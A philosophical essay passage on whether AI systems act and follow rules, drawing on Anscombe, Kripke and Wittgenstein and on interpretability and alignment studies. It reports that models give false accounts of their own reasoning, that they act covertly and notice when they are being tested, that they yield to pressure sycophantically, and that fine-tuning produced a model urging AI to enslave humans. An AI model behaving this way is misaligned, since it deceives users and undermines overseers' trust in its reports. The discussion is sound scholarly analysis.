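A system therefore has to meet two requirements to act in Frankfurt's sense. Its behaviour must be subject to correction when something interferes, even if nothing ever does, and the system itself must do the correcting, not just some part of it or something outside it. A thermostat meets the first requirement, since it turns up the boiler when someone opens a window. Almost nobody thinks that a thermostat acts, so the distinction between action and other behaviour must depend mostly on the second requirement, which Frankfurt explains less fully.

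### Anscombe's man at the pump

*The Guidance Theory of Action* argues that existing versions of the guidance theory are problematic and recommends the approach of the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe asks when we can properly ask a person who is moving "Why are you doing that?", in the sense that asks for a reason. She asks this instead of asking what has to be added to a movement to make it an action.

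Her main example is a man pumping water into the tank that supplies a house where leaders of a murderous regime live. Someone has poisoned the source to kill them, and the man knows this. If we ask him why he is moving his arm up and down, he answers that he is pumping. If we ask why he is pumping, he answers that he is filling the tank, and if we ask why he is filling it, he answers that he is poisoning the people in the house. Each answer describes what he is doing more broadly, and Anscombe thinks they all describe one action.

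He is also making the pump click, casting a shadow on some rocks, and producing chemical changes in his nerves. If we asked him why he was producing those changes, he might say that he wasn't aware of doing so. For Anscombe, this answer shows that the question doesn't apply and that he is not producing the changes intentionally. The same is true of the answer "I only noticed it because I heard the clicking." But the question does apply if he answers "for no particular reason," just as the question of how much money someone has in his pocket applies even if the answer is "none."

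This is why Anscombe requires knowledge without observation. The man doesn't have to watch his arm to find out that he is pumping. He might still be wrong, if the pipe has burst and no water is reaching the tank. Anscombe explains this kind of mistake by comparing a shopper who has a list with a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective writes "butter" when the shopper has bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's record. But if the shopper's list says "butter" and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he does. An agent's knowledge of his own action is like the shopper's list because his action is supposed to match it.

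The shopper has made a mistake, but he need not have broken any rule, because the standard he failed to meet comes from his own intention. Winch's argument would imply that he had broken one.

Her account also gives the right result about the climber. Hunter notes that the climber completely lacks this kind of knowledge. He presumably finds out that he is letting go by feeling the rope slip. Hunter argues that Davidson, at least in his early papers, agreed with Anscombe that an agent must be aware of her action. He admits that it is then puzzling that Davidson never used this to answer the problem of deviant causes. Awareness may not explain enough. We could know what we are doing without looking because we are in control of it, and this knowledge would then be a sign of control rather than what control consists in.

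Davidson gave the most famous counterexample. A man presses hard as he writes, hoping to make ten legible carbon copies. He does not know whether he is succeeding, but if he is, he is making ten copies intentionally. Anscombe's defenders can reply that he knows he is writing, or trying to make copies. That is plausible, but it means that an agent need not know everything he is doing intentionally, as long as he knows what he is doing under some description.

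It is less clear how the account applies to animals. Anscombe thought that a cat stalking a bird has an intention, although it can't express one, so she didn't think that having intentions requires being able to answer "Why?". But she explained an agent's knowledge largely through the answers people give, and a cat can't give such answers.

A system acts intentionally in Anscombe's sense only if the question "Why?" has a true answer that gives its aim and not just a cause of its behaviour. It must also know what it is doing without first examining what it has done. A system that worked out its aims by reading a record of its own behaviour would know them by observation, as Anscombe's detective knows what the shopper he is following buys.

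### A norm without a rule

Some philosophers of biology start with much simpler beings. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde propose three conditions for agency. Unlike the usual definitions in engineering and cognitive science, these conditions do not take action for granted.

The first condition is individuality, which means that an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a pen make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues think much the same is true of clocks and most robots, whose boundaries depend on what their makers or users want from them. If every agent needed an observer to mark it off, that observer would need another, and so on. A living cell avoids this regress because it produces and maintains the membrane that separates it from everything else.

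An agent must also be a source of activity and not merely undergo what its environment does to it. It need not supply the energy for that activity. When a bird glides, the wind supplies nearly all the energy, while the bird steers with small movements of its wings. Barandiaran and colleagues also doubt that we can identify the source just by measuring whether changes in the system tend to come before changes in its surroundings. In their view, an agent modulates its own interaction with the environment.

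The last condition is that the agent must regulate this activity in relation to a norm, which comes from the agent's need to keep itself in existence. A bacterium swims towards sugar, which it needs to live. If it swam towards poison instead, it would be doing badly by a standard that nobody set for it. This condition seems to explain why a tremor caused by Parkinson's disease is not an action. The tremor originates in the patient's body, but the patient isn't regulating it to achieve anything.

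Putting these conditions together, they define agency as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its interaction with its environment and helps to sustain itself by doing so. They think even very simple precursors of cells can meet this definition, and that something that isn't alive could in principle meet it too. A candle flame doesn't meet it, because although the flame keeps itself going for a while by melting wax and drawing in air, it does nothing different when the wax runs low. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, still grounds agency in self-maintaining systems of this general kind.

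The definition is better at identifying agents than at identifying their actions. When a man sweats, his body regulates its exchange of heat with its surroundings, and this helps to keep him alive. Sweating seems to meet all three conditions, but it isn't something he does in the way that walking into the shade is. Barandiaran and colleagues require the agent as a whole, and not just one of its parts, to drive its activity, but Burge and Frankfurt had trouble drawing that same distinction.

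A hunger striker raises the opposite problem, because her refusal to eat is clearly an action but harms the body whose survival was supposed to supply the norm. To cover her, the account needs norms besides staying alive, perhaps ones that sustain a habit or a way of life. Some of those norms will depend on rules, since nobody could be on hunger strike, rather than merely not eating, without some understanding of demands, protests and what would count as giving in.

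## Can an AI system follow a rule?

If acting requires the ability to follow rules, an AI system that cannot follow rules cannot act. A pocket calculator, a simpler system, shows 125 when someone enters 68 + 57, so its answer fits the rule for addition. But Saul Kripke argued that nothing in the calculator itself makes addition the rule its answers ought to match.

### Calculators that break down

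Kripke sketched this argument in a footnote to his 1982 book and developed it in lectures two years later. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, set out one of the lectures, then still unpublished, from a transcript. Kripke argues against functionalism, which in its simplest version compares having a mind to running a program. In the lecture he speaks for himself, not on Wittgenstein's behalf as in the book.

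Kripke explains that no machine with a fixed amount of memory can give the product of every pair of numbers we might enter, so that can't be what makes such a machine count as multiplying. An ideal machine with unlimited memory could give every product, but every physical machine sometimes malfunctions and eventually breaks down. What a real machine does therefore fits other functions as well as it fits multiplication. One is a function Burgess calls "nultiplication", which gives the product of any two numbers smaller than N and otherwise gives 0, where N is greater than the number of particles in the visible universe.

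Saying that the machine would give products if it didn't malfunction doesn't show that it multiplies, because a machine malfunctions only if it fails to do what it is supposed to do, and we can't learn from physics what that is. Suppose a loose contact makes a calculator show 5 whenever someone enters a number above 56. The calculator is broken if it is meant to add, but if somebody built it to compute quus, it works perfectly and tightening the contact would ruin it. Jeff Buechner, who defends Kripke in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011), points out that the appeal to malfunction is circular, because we have to set a machine's breakdowns aside to know which function it computes, but we have to know which function it computes to know which events are breakdowns.

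In practice we avoid this circularity by asking what the calculator's designers intended. Their intentions give its answers a standard of correctness, but only the designers and users apply that standard.

Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, defends the usual account of how a physical system computes a function, and argues that it escapes Kripke's objection without being circular. For instance, we could describe normal conditions in purely physical terms, such as a certain range of temperatures and no gaps in the wiring. An engineer can find a gap without knowing what the calculator is for, but she needs to know what it is for to tell whether the gap is a fault, because the maker of the novelty calculator put its gap there on purpose.

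Burgess mentions another reply, inspired by the philosopher David Lewis. Perhaps some functions are more natural than others, whatever anyone thinks of them, just as a crystal has planes along which it tends to split. If addition is the most natural function close to what the calculator does, then addition is what it computes. Burgess finds this hard to believe but offers no argument against it. A more specific problem is that the reply gives the wrong result for the novelty calculator. Its maker wanted it to compute quus, so its answers aren't mistakes, even though addition is more natural.

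Kripke's argument seems right about calculators, but it doesn't show that people avoid the same problem. Nobody designed Ruth's brain, and the sceptic can also ask what makes it true that the calculator's designer meant addition. Unlike the calculator, Ruth can take part in deciding whether an answer is right.

Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View*, extends the argument to computers in general. He asks which of a computer's users gets to stipulate the function it computes, and leaves the question open. The question is a practical one for language models, because the company that trained the model, the shop that puts it on a website and the customer who types a complaint may all want it to do different things.

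### Symbols and reading machines

Wittgenstein notices that we sometimes talk as if a machine's future movements were already inside it, like objects in a drawer that we only have to take out. We forget that its parts might bend, break or melt. He thinks we do this because we use machines, and drawings of them, as symbols. Someone can work out from a drawing of a crankshaft and a piston where the piston must go, even though an actual piston may jam. She does this much as she would work out the twenty-fifth number in the series 1, 4, 9, 16.

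Kripke read Wittgenstein as distinguishing a program from the computer that runs it. Gandon (2019), in *Die Machine als Symbol ihrer Wirkungsweise*, doubts this because Wittgenstein's examples are ordinary mechanisms, such as a pin in a socket. Gandon traces the passage to kinematics, a theory of machines that Wittgenstein encountered as an engineering student, which treats the rigidity of a machine's parts as a rule rather than an experimental finding. Gandon also quotes Wittgenstein's 1930 remark, "The machine has not committed itself to anything." On both readings, how a machine ought to move depends on how we use it as a symbol.

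Engineers design pistons and calculators, but nobody designed the procedure by which a language model adds. Wittgenstein's "reading-machines" are closer to a language model. They are people, or other creatures, trained to read aloud whether or not they understand the words. At first a pupil makes random noises at the sight of a word, and some of them happen to be right. Later he gets nearly every word right, and his teacher declares that he can read. Wittgenstein thinks it makes no sense to ask which word was the first he really read, because the change was in his behaviour as a whole. The question would make sense for a machine that turned marks into sounds as a pianola turns punched paper into music, because such a machine would begin to read when somebody connected certain wires.

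A language model resembles the pupil, because it acquired its abilities through training, but it also resembles the pianola, because we can examine its wiring. Wittgenstein imagines someone objecting that if we knew enough about the pupil's brain, we could see the moment when the "reading connection" formed. He asks how we know that there must be such a connection.

We can look inside artificial networks. Nanda, Chan, Lieberum and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small network to add as one does on a clock face, but with 113 hours instead of 12. The network first memorised the sums it was shown, and much later it quite suddenly began to get new ones right. But the mechanism that handled new sums had been growing gradually since long before then. So Wittgenstein's point seems to hold even when we can see all the connections,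 and there may have been no first sum that the network really added.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how a much larger network adds. They examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the smaller models made by their employer, Anthropic. They replaced parts of the network with more interpretable components, called features, and traced which features contributed to an output. They then suppressed or boosted features in the original model to see whether the output changed as they expected. They report that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but addition was one of the successes.

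The model does not add 36 and 59 as children learn to at school. It works along two pathways at once:

- One pathway estimates the size of the answer. It treats the numbers as roughly 36 and roughly 60, and arrives at something around 92.
- The other pathway deals only with the last digits. A feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 favours answers ending in 5, like an entry in a memorised table.

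The model's answer is 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. But when someone asks how it got 95, its explanation is that it added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

The model may still be following the rule for addition. That rule determines which answers are right, and carrying is only one method of finding them. Someone who adds with an abacus or by counting marbles may be following the rule too. The study does show that the model fits the rule for carrying without following it, at least when it answers straight away. It might well carry if it wrote out the columns first.

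We could not have discovered this from the model's answers. Suppose its estimate for 36 + 59 had been too low, at around 83. It would then have answered 85, the closest number ending in 5, which is also what a child gets by forgetting to carry. A teacher would tell both of them to remember the 1, but only the child's mistake would have come from forgetting it. Winch recommended looking beyond what someone does to how other people react, and for a network it also helps to examine its internal computation.

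Looking inside the model doesn't refute Kripke's sceptic, however. The features explain why it produces 95, but not why it should. If the estimate had been too low, the features would have explained 85 equally well. To call 85 an error, we have to bring in the rule for addition from somewhere else.

### What models report about their own working

The model's account of carrying the 1 is false. Its training included many explanations of addition by people who carry, so it learnt to explain addition as they do. It learnt how to get the answers separately from learning to explain them.

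The model also gives false accounts of other calculations. According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, it described using a calculator on a harder problem when it had guessed the answer and got it wrong. Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* explains that when someone told the model what answer to expect, it settled on that number first and then found steps that led to it.

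Newer models that write out their reasoning before answering are not entirely reliable either. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and identified the cases where a model's answer depended on the hint. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning in only about 25% of these cases, and in DeepSeek R1's in about 39%.

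Other results are more favourable. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio 2026) surveys studies in which models trained to behave in a particular way could then describe this behaviour when asked. In another study, Jack Lindsey inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's internal activity. The model could sometimes report what he had inserted, though very unreliably.

Someone who gives a false report of their reasons may still be following a rule, because people are often wrong about why they do things. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason.

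A true report of why someone acted doesn't prove that they were following a rule, either. Browne (2018), in *Acting for a Reason*, imagines a stranger who has never come across signposts. He reaches a crossroads, sees a plank with a tapered end, and turns left. He may truly say that looking at the piece of wood made him decide to turn left, but he still wasn't following the sign. Browne contrasts him with a friend who turns left without thinking and can point to the sign to explain herself. She takes the sign as a reason to turn left, whereas it only caused the stranger to do so.

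This makes a model's explanations hard to use as evidence. We trust what the friend tells us because people who follow signs usually know that they do. We don't yet have the same reason to trust a model, because it may have produced its explanation independently of its answer.

### Rules that developers write down

Developers also write rules for models in plain language. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, and Anthropic publishes a "constitution" for Claude. The January 2026 version of the constitution contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons, but mostly explains what Anthropic wants and why, because Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules.

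*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trains models to reason from such a text. A model first answers requests with the relevant rules in its prompt, and writes out how they apply. Its developers then remove the rules from these examples and train the model on the rest, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. In a later round of training, a second model that can see the rules grades the first model's answers. Guan and colleagues report that models trained this way were harder to trick into breaking the rules and refused fewer harmless requests.

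A model that reasons from a rule before answering looks much more like a rule-follower than a calculator does. But applying a text raises Wittgenstein's regress. Suppose a shop's chatbot has to apply the policy "We give refunds within 30 days of delivery". A courier left a customer's kettle with her neighbour on 1 June, she collected it on 4 June, and she complained on 2 July. She is a day late if the kettle was delivered when the neighbour received it, but in time if it was delivered when she collected it. The shop could add that delivery includes handing the goods to someone acting for the customer, but then the chatbot has to decide whether the neighbour was acting for her. Any reasoning it might write about this would be more text, and it would still have to get from that text to a decision.

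So training a model to reason from a written rule only moves the regress from the rule to the reasoning. But a human clerk is in the same position, since she also has to stop interpreting at some point and decide. Wittgenstein concluded from the regress that following a rule can't always involve interpreting it, not that nobody follows rules. If the regress doesn't rule out that the clerk is following the policy, it doesn't rule it out for the chatbot either.

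Stout's test for a rational agent, which iron fails, is whether its behaviour changes when the rules do. If the shop changes "30 days" to "14 days" in the chatbot's instructions, the chatbot will stop offering this customer a refund on either reading of "delivery", so by this test it is responding to the rule. A model that has learnt a rule in training is a little more like the iron. If its developer revises the published document, the model will carry on as before until somebody retrains it or shows it the new version. A clerk who has missed a memo will also carry on as before, although she could ask whether the policy has changed.

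### Do models generalise as their trainers intend?

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research used deliberative alignment to teach two models, OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o4-mini, not to deceive people or break rules in secret. The models were tested in 26 sets of situations unlike those used in training. o3 acted covertly in 13% of tests before the training and 0.4% afterwards, and o4-mini in 8.7% before and 0.3% afterwards. So the models did much more than memorise their training cases.

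However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that someone might be testing them. The researchers found that this awareness itself made covert behaviour rarer, so they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

This is rather like the choice between plus and quus. The rules "never act covertly" and "never act covertly when someone may be testing you" require the same behaviour whenever the model thinks it is being tested. Unlike with quus, though, a model might actually follow the second rule, and we can get some evidence about which rule describes it better by changing what it believes about its situation. Such experiments can't establish which rule the model ought to follow. We call covert behaviour outside a test a mistake because of what the developers intended, as Kripke's argument would lead us to expect.

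Training can also teach a model something quite different from what its examples seem to contain. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers about 20% of the time to a chosen set of questions unrelated to code, sometimes recommending that AI enslave humanity. The effect disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a class on security, even though the code was the same.

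Ginsborg's parrot also went beyond its training when it said "green" to a green apple, but people find that extension natural. A model may learn a pattern that nobody finds natural until they see the results. This is a reason to doubt that the model has learnt the rule its trainers had in mind, but not to doubt that it has learnt something general.

### Are models only objects in a human practice?

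Fenoglio argues that experiments cannot settle whether a model follows rules. He relies on Brandom's view that speakers keep score of one another's commitments and entitlements. When a chatbot tells a customer that she is due a refund, the customer interprets the sentence, assesses it and decides whether to rely on it. On Fenoglio's account, only people enforce the standards of correctness and are accountable, and the output has whatever standing people give it. People take the model's outputs into account when they keep score, but the model does not keep score itself. Fenoglio thinks this would remain true however capable models became.

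Fenoglio holds that undertaking a commitment means having a place in a practice where others can challenge you, penalise you and stop treating you as entitled to what you say. He calls this criterion positional rather than behavioural, and holds that no behaviour could show that a model meets it. He allows that future institutions might give artificial systems such a place. He doesn't think studies of self-reports count against his view, because they concern what causes a model's outputs and not whether it has committed itself to anything. In one experiment he discusses, interacting models settled on shared conventions. He regards these as stable patterns that still need people to treat them as norms at some stage.

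He is surely right that a stable pattern isn't yet a norm, but models do more than fall into patterns. People constantly correct them in training and in conversation, and models also assess one another, as the grading model does in deliberative alignment. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath, Kundu and colleagues (2022) had a model use written principles to criticise its own answers and then rewrite those answers. A model also judged which of two answers better fitted the principles, and its judgements helped to train the final system. In an ordinary conversation, a chatbot can do what looks a good deal like keeping score, by pointing out that a customer's second message contradicts her first or by withdrawing its own claim when she shows that it was wrong.

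Fenoglio can reply that people designed these procedures and decide whether to accept the results. Both points are true, but the models could still be keeping score. An apprentice referee applies rules that others wrote, and her supervisor can overrule her, but she still judges whether a player is offside.

Fenoglio also appeals to Kripke's argument that no fact about an isolated system determines what counts as applying a rule correctly. But the argument applies equally to an isolated person, and a model that thousands of people correct every day is hardly isolated.

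A purely positional criterion faces a more general difficulty. If having a place in a practice depended only on how people treat something, they could give a thermostat a place by challenging and penalising it. That is absurd, because a thermostat can't respond to a challenge. But if having a place also depends on being able to respond to challenges, then how something behaves matters to whether it could have one, and experiments on models are relevant after all.

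Fenoglio's argument is more convincing as a claim about how AI systems are currently set up. When Anna tells Ben that her fence is green, she cannot escape the commitment by starting a new conversation. If a chatbot tells a customer on Monday that a refund is due, it may have no record of this on Tuesday unless the shop has given it one. If the chatbot was wrong, the shop loses the customer's trust and perhaps her business, while the chatbot has nothing of its own to lose. Some systems now keep memories between conversations, so at least the difference in memory could disappear without any change in the underlying model.

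### Present systems on the ladder

Current language models easily meet the first condition for following a rule, regularity. They also meet the second, because correction has shaped what they do. This is clearest in the later stages of training, when people or other models grade whole answers. The first stage only trains the model to predict the next token of existing text, whether or not that text is correct.

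The third condition is sensitivity to one's own mistakes, which the child showed by taking back the blue spoon. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a model that its developers rewarded only for correct final answers in a set format. Nobody showed it how to check its work, but it learnt to stop partway through a problem, reconsider a step and try something else. Like the child, it did this without anyone pointing out an error.

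But a model might be responding to disapproval instead of to mistakes. Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked models whether they were sure of their answers. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. That model is long out of date, but the test is still a good one. A system that takes back a correct 125 as readily as a mistaken 115 when someone questions it is not sensitive to mistakes in addition, however often it corrects itself. So we should credit a model with this sensitivity only for particular tasks, where it both catches its own errors and stands by its correct answers.

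The fourth condition is grasping a rule as a reason, as the adult did when sorting the green spoon according to the instructions. The chatbot with the refund policy in its instructions does something similar, since its answers change with the policy and it can cite the policy to support them. It is harder to say whether the chatbot treats the policy as a reason, as Browne's friend treats the signpost. Its answers depend on the policy in the right way, but its explanations are weaker evidence than hers.

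The ladder suggests that anyone who meets a more demanding condition also meets the easier ones, and children develop roughly in this order. Models don't. Unlike the child learning to count by twos, who couldn't explain her rule, Claude 3.5 Haiku can explain the rule for carrying, but it doesn't use that rule when it adds. An early model could recite the rules of arithmetic and then abandon a correct sum under slight pressure. So when a model explains a rule fluently, we can't infer that it has the simpler abilities that a person who gave the same explanation would normally have.

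## Do AI outputs come from goals, reasons and control, as actions do?

If actions depend on causes, control or self-maintenance, an AI system might act even if it cannot follow rules. We can test this by varying how the tool call that deletes a file comes about. In each version, a firm's disk is nearly full, the line `delete_file("accounts.csv")` reaches the software that executes tool calls, and the file disappears.

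- (a) A plan. Someone has asked an AI agent to free some space. It lists the files, writes that accounts.csv looks like an old duplicate, deletes it, and checks how much space there is now.
- (b) An unlucky draw. The agent has worked out that accounts_old.csv is the duplicate, and it starts to write a call deleting that file. After "accounts", the token "_old" has a score of 4 and ".csv" has a score of 0. If no other token has a real chance, their probabilities are about 0.982 and 0.018. The software draws ".csv", as it would in about one run in 56.
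- (c) A misreading. A trainee asks a chatbot how to delete files, and it gives the line as an example. Because of a bug, the software executes it.
- (d) A script. There is no language model. A programmer has written a script that issues the line every Friday at six.

### Three accounts and four deletions

On the repaired causal theory, the planned deletion is an action if the agent has states that work as a desire to free space and a belief that deleting this file will free it, and these states cause the call and keep adjusting what follows. Philosophers disagree about whether any AI system has such states. Suppose this one does, and that accounts.csv was the firm's only copy of its accounts. Then the agent deleted the file intentionally but destroyed the only copy unintentionally, much as the woman at the light switch unintentionally alerted the burglar.

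The unlucky draw resembles a slip. A clerk who means to click on one folder and clicks on its neighbour has still done something, because she meant to click. Similarly, if the agent acts in (a), it probably acts in (b) too, because it meant to issue a delete command, even though it deleted the wrong file. The randomness of the draw doesn't rule this out, since the software may have drawn every token in (a) at random too. The draw also differs from a spasm in the clerk's finger. A spasm would take the click out of her control altogether, so the click would not be her action, whereas the draw changed one token in a call that the model otherwise shaped.

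The causal theory implies that if answering the trainee was an action, the chatbot in (c) deleted the file unintentionally. It was not trying to delete anything, but on Davidson's view deleting the file is another description of what it did when it answered. A television presenter in San Diego did something similar in 2017. He repeated a girl's remark that Alexa had ordered her a dollhouse, and viewers complained that their own Amazon speakers had tried to order one. He spoke intentionally and triggered the orders by speaking, but he wasn't trying to buy anything.

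The script has no beliefs or desires, so the Friday deletion is the programmer's doing and not the script's, just as an alarm clock's ringing is the doing of whoever set it.

On Frankfurt's account, the question is whether the system guides the deletion. In (a) the agent reads the software's report and would try again if the deletion had failed, so its behaviour is subject to correction. Whether the system does the correcting depends on what we count as the system. The model alone can't respond to the report until other software runs it again, but the model and this software together can correct the behaviour, and "AI agent" usually refers to the two together. In (b) the agent can't take back a token, but it might notice the wrong name in the report and restore the file. If it was ready to do that, it had some control over the deletion. In (c) the chatbot may guide its answer, but it doesn't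 guide the deletion, since it has no information that its answer could affect a file. The script doesn't guide anything either. Even if the programmer made it retry whenever the file was locked, it would adjust only as a thermostat does.

None of the four is an action on the biological account of Barandiaran and colleagues, because the system's existence does not depend on how much space the firm has. The firm sets the task, and engineers decide where the system begins and ends. This verdict is clear, but it doesn't help us distinguish a planned deletion from a bug.

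| Version | Causal theory | Guidance | Biological account |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Plan | Intentional action, if the agent has beliefs and desires | Action, if the model and its software count as one system | Not an action |
| (b) Unlucky draw | Unintentional deletion, on the same condition | Depends on whether the agent was ready to notice and correct it | Not an action |
| (c) Misreading | Unintentional deletion, if answering the trainee was an action | Deletion not guided | Not an action |
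| (d) Script | Not the script's action | Not guided | Not an action |

### Would the system adapt if its outputs had other effects?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its outputs had different effects. A policy is a system's way of selecting an output in each situation. Their definition doesn't mention beliefs or desires. They wanted a formal definition because people who model the safety of AI systems often just assume that certain parts of a system are agents, and this can lead to mistakes.

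Suppose a system has to free as much disk space as possible with one command. Deleting a certain file frees 10 GB and compressing it frees 4 GB, so the system deletes it. The firm using the system then sets its computers to move deleted files to a recycle bin on the same disk. Deleting now frees nothing, and compressing still frees 4 GB. If the system switches to compressing, it was deleting files because of what deletion achieved. If it keeps deleting them, the effect of its output made no difference to what it did.

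The agent in (a) passes this test if it switches once it has read about the recycle bin or seen that the disk is still full. The Friday script fails the test. The chatbot in (c) may adapt its answers to what helps trainees, but it would have given the same example whether or not the software was going to execute it. So even if the chatbot is an agent, the effect on the file is not why it produced this output. The test is less useful for (b), because it applies to policies, and the draw departed from the policy's usual result.

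It is also unclear whose adaptation counts. If the programmer notices the recycle bin and rewrites the script, the script and the programmer together have adapted. A language model might keep deleting files throughout a conversation and change only when its developers retrain it. We have to decide whether the programmer or the retraining is part of the system before we can apply the test. Frankfurt had a similar difficulty distinguishing an agent's own adjustments from those of a mechanism.

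### Butlin on reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system tries different outputs, receives numerical rewards, and learns to produce outputs that earn more in the long run. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that such systems are sensitive to instrumental value, the value something has because of what it leads to. For example, suppose a system can either collect 1 point now or open a door, which earns nothing, and collect 10 points behind it at the next step. If a point at the next step is worth 0.9 of a point now, opening the door is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 points, so the system will learn to open it.

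As Dung explains in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Butlin goes further and argues that some of these systems act for reasons. A "model-based" system chooses outputs by representing which states they lead to and how valuable those states are. So it acts on facts that count in favour of what it does, given its goals. A "model-free" system has only learnt that opening the door tends to earn points. If the 10 points become a penalty, a model-based system can stop opening the door as soon as it learns of the change, while a model-free one has to unlearn the habit. Psychologists test animals similarly by training a rat to press a lever for food, making the food unappealing, and seeing whether the rat still presses.

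Dung accepts that this is goal-directed control but doubts that it amounts to acting for reasons. The human brain also calculates the likely results of movements, using representations that the person can't reflect on, and we don't usually regard these calculations as the person's reasons. Dung suggests that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them. He leaves open whether there are other ways to act for reasons.

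But the brain's calculations may fail to be a person's reasons only because they bypass her other beliefs and desires. In a simple model-based system, the calculation may draw on everything the system represents and so bypass nothing. This weakens the comparison, though it doesn't show that the system has reasons. If acting for reasons always required reflection, a baby who reaches for a ring would not be acting for a reason, and we would need another explanation of why her reach is an action.

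It is also unclear how much of Butlin's argument applies to language models. Developers first train them to predict text, but often add reinforcement learning afterwards. Wong notes that this seems to give ChatGPT its own goals, at least in some sense. But rewarding certain outputs in training doesn't show that the finished model represents the reward or anything else it is trying to bring about. A model that has learnt to delete duplicates might be like the system that opens the door out of habit.

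### Beliefs and desires in language agents

In "AI Wellbeing" (2025), Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue that some systems built on language models already have beliefs and desires. They discuss agents like those that Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2023) put in a small simulated town. Each of the 25 characters had a written record of its observations, plans and reflections. Software gave relevant parts of this record to a language model, whose output determined what the character did next. One character started out wanting to hold a Valentine's Day party. The characters spread the invitations, and five of those invited came at the right time.

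Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that each of the leading theories implies that these agents have beliefs and desires. If beliefs are representations that play a certain role in causing behaviour, entries such as "the party starts at five" seem to qualify. If believing something means being disposed to behave in certain ways, or being best interpreted as believing it, the agents seem to have beliefs too.

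One objection is that the sentences in the record have meaning only because people give it to them. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, holds that Davidson's theory requires states that are about things without depending on outside interpretation, and that no current system has such states. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's defenders can answer that the characters act on the record whether or not anybody reads it. Someone who thinks a causal role is never enough for meaning would not be satisfied, but would need to explain what else gives brain states their meaning.

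Another objection is that a written record or chain of reasoning may have little influence on what a system does. We can test this by changing "accounts.csv is a duplicate" to "accounts.csv is the only copy" just before the planned deletion. If the agent then leaves the file alone, the sentence was influencing its behavior in some of the ways a belief would.

### What a model represents, reports and does

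Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, ran experiments of this general kind on gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small model from OpenAI. The model had to find its way through a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text, collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole grid but not its earlier moves, wrote some reasoning, and chose to move left, right, up or down. The main analysis covered 200 attempts and 3,194 decisions.

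To find out what the model represented, Okcu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on its internal activity to identify its position, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. They also asked the model about the same situations. Finally, they estimated from its moves how much it valued each state, and calculated how much expected value each move gave up, given the situation indicated by its internal activity. For example, if moving up had an expected value of 3 and the model moved left, which had an expected value of 1, it gave up 2.

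The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. But in situations the classifiers hadn't been trained on, they identified the model's exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards. So the model's moves seem to have become more consistent with its beliefs and values without its beliefs becoming more precise. We shouldn't rely much on the exact size of the gaps, though, because even after reasoning, the estimated values predicted only 45.2% of the model's moves in new situations, and guessing among four moves would get about 25% right.

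The model's reports sometimes had little to do with its moves. Okcu and colleagues illustrate this with three cases in which it correctly reported a wall in one direction and moved in that direction anyway. In another analysis, they recorded 682 occasions when its preferred move changed while it was reasoning. At least one of its reports about its current situation changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, on only 14 of these occasions.

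Changing the stated reasoning changed the model's choice. In 396 tests, the model received the grid from one decision followed by part of its reasoning from another, and had to choose at once. It gave the move that had originally followed the borrowed reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much of the reasoning was included, and gave the move it had originally made on that grid 0.13 to 0.17.

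A single sentence could also be enough to change the model's move. The researchers added a claim that its second-favourite move was correct, and looked at the 201 cases in which the model had eventually made a different move without the claim. If it had given that eventual move a probability below 0.7, it always switched to the suggested one. If the probability was 0.95 or more, it switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed its preference in only 9.6% of cases, so the interruption alone can't explain the result.

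This supports Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini up to a point, since it shows that written reasoning can control what a model does. But the added sentence gave no evidence for the move it recommended. Someone who knew where the walls were would normally want a reason to go another way. Further reasoning by the model might have raised the same question, but Okcu and colleagues made it choose immediately after the change.

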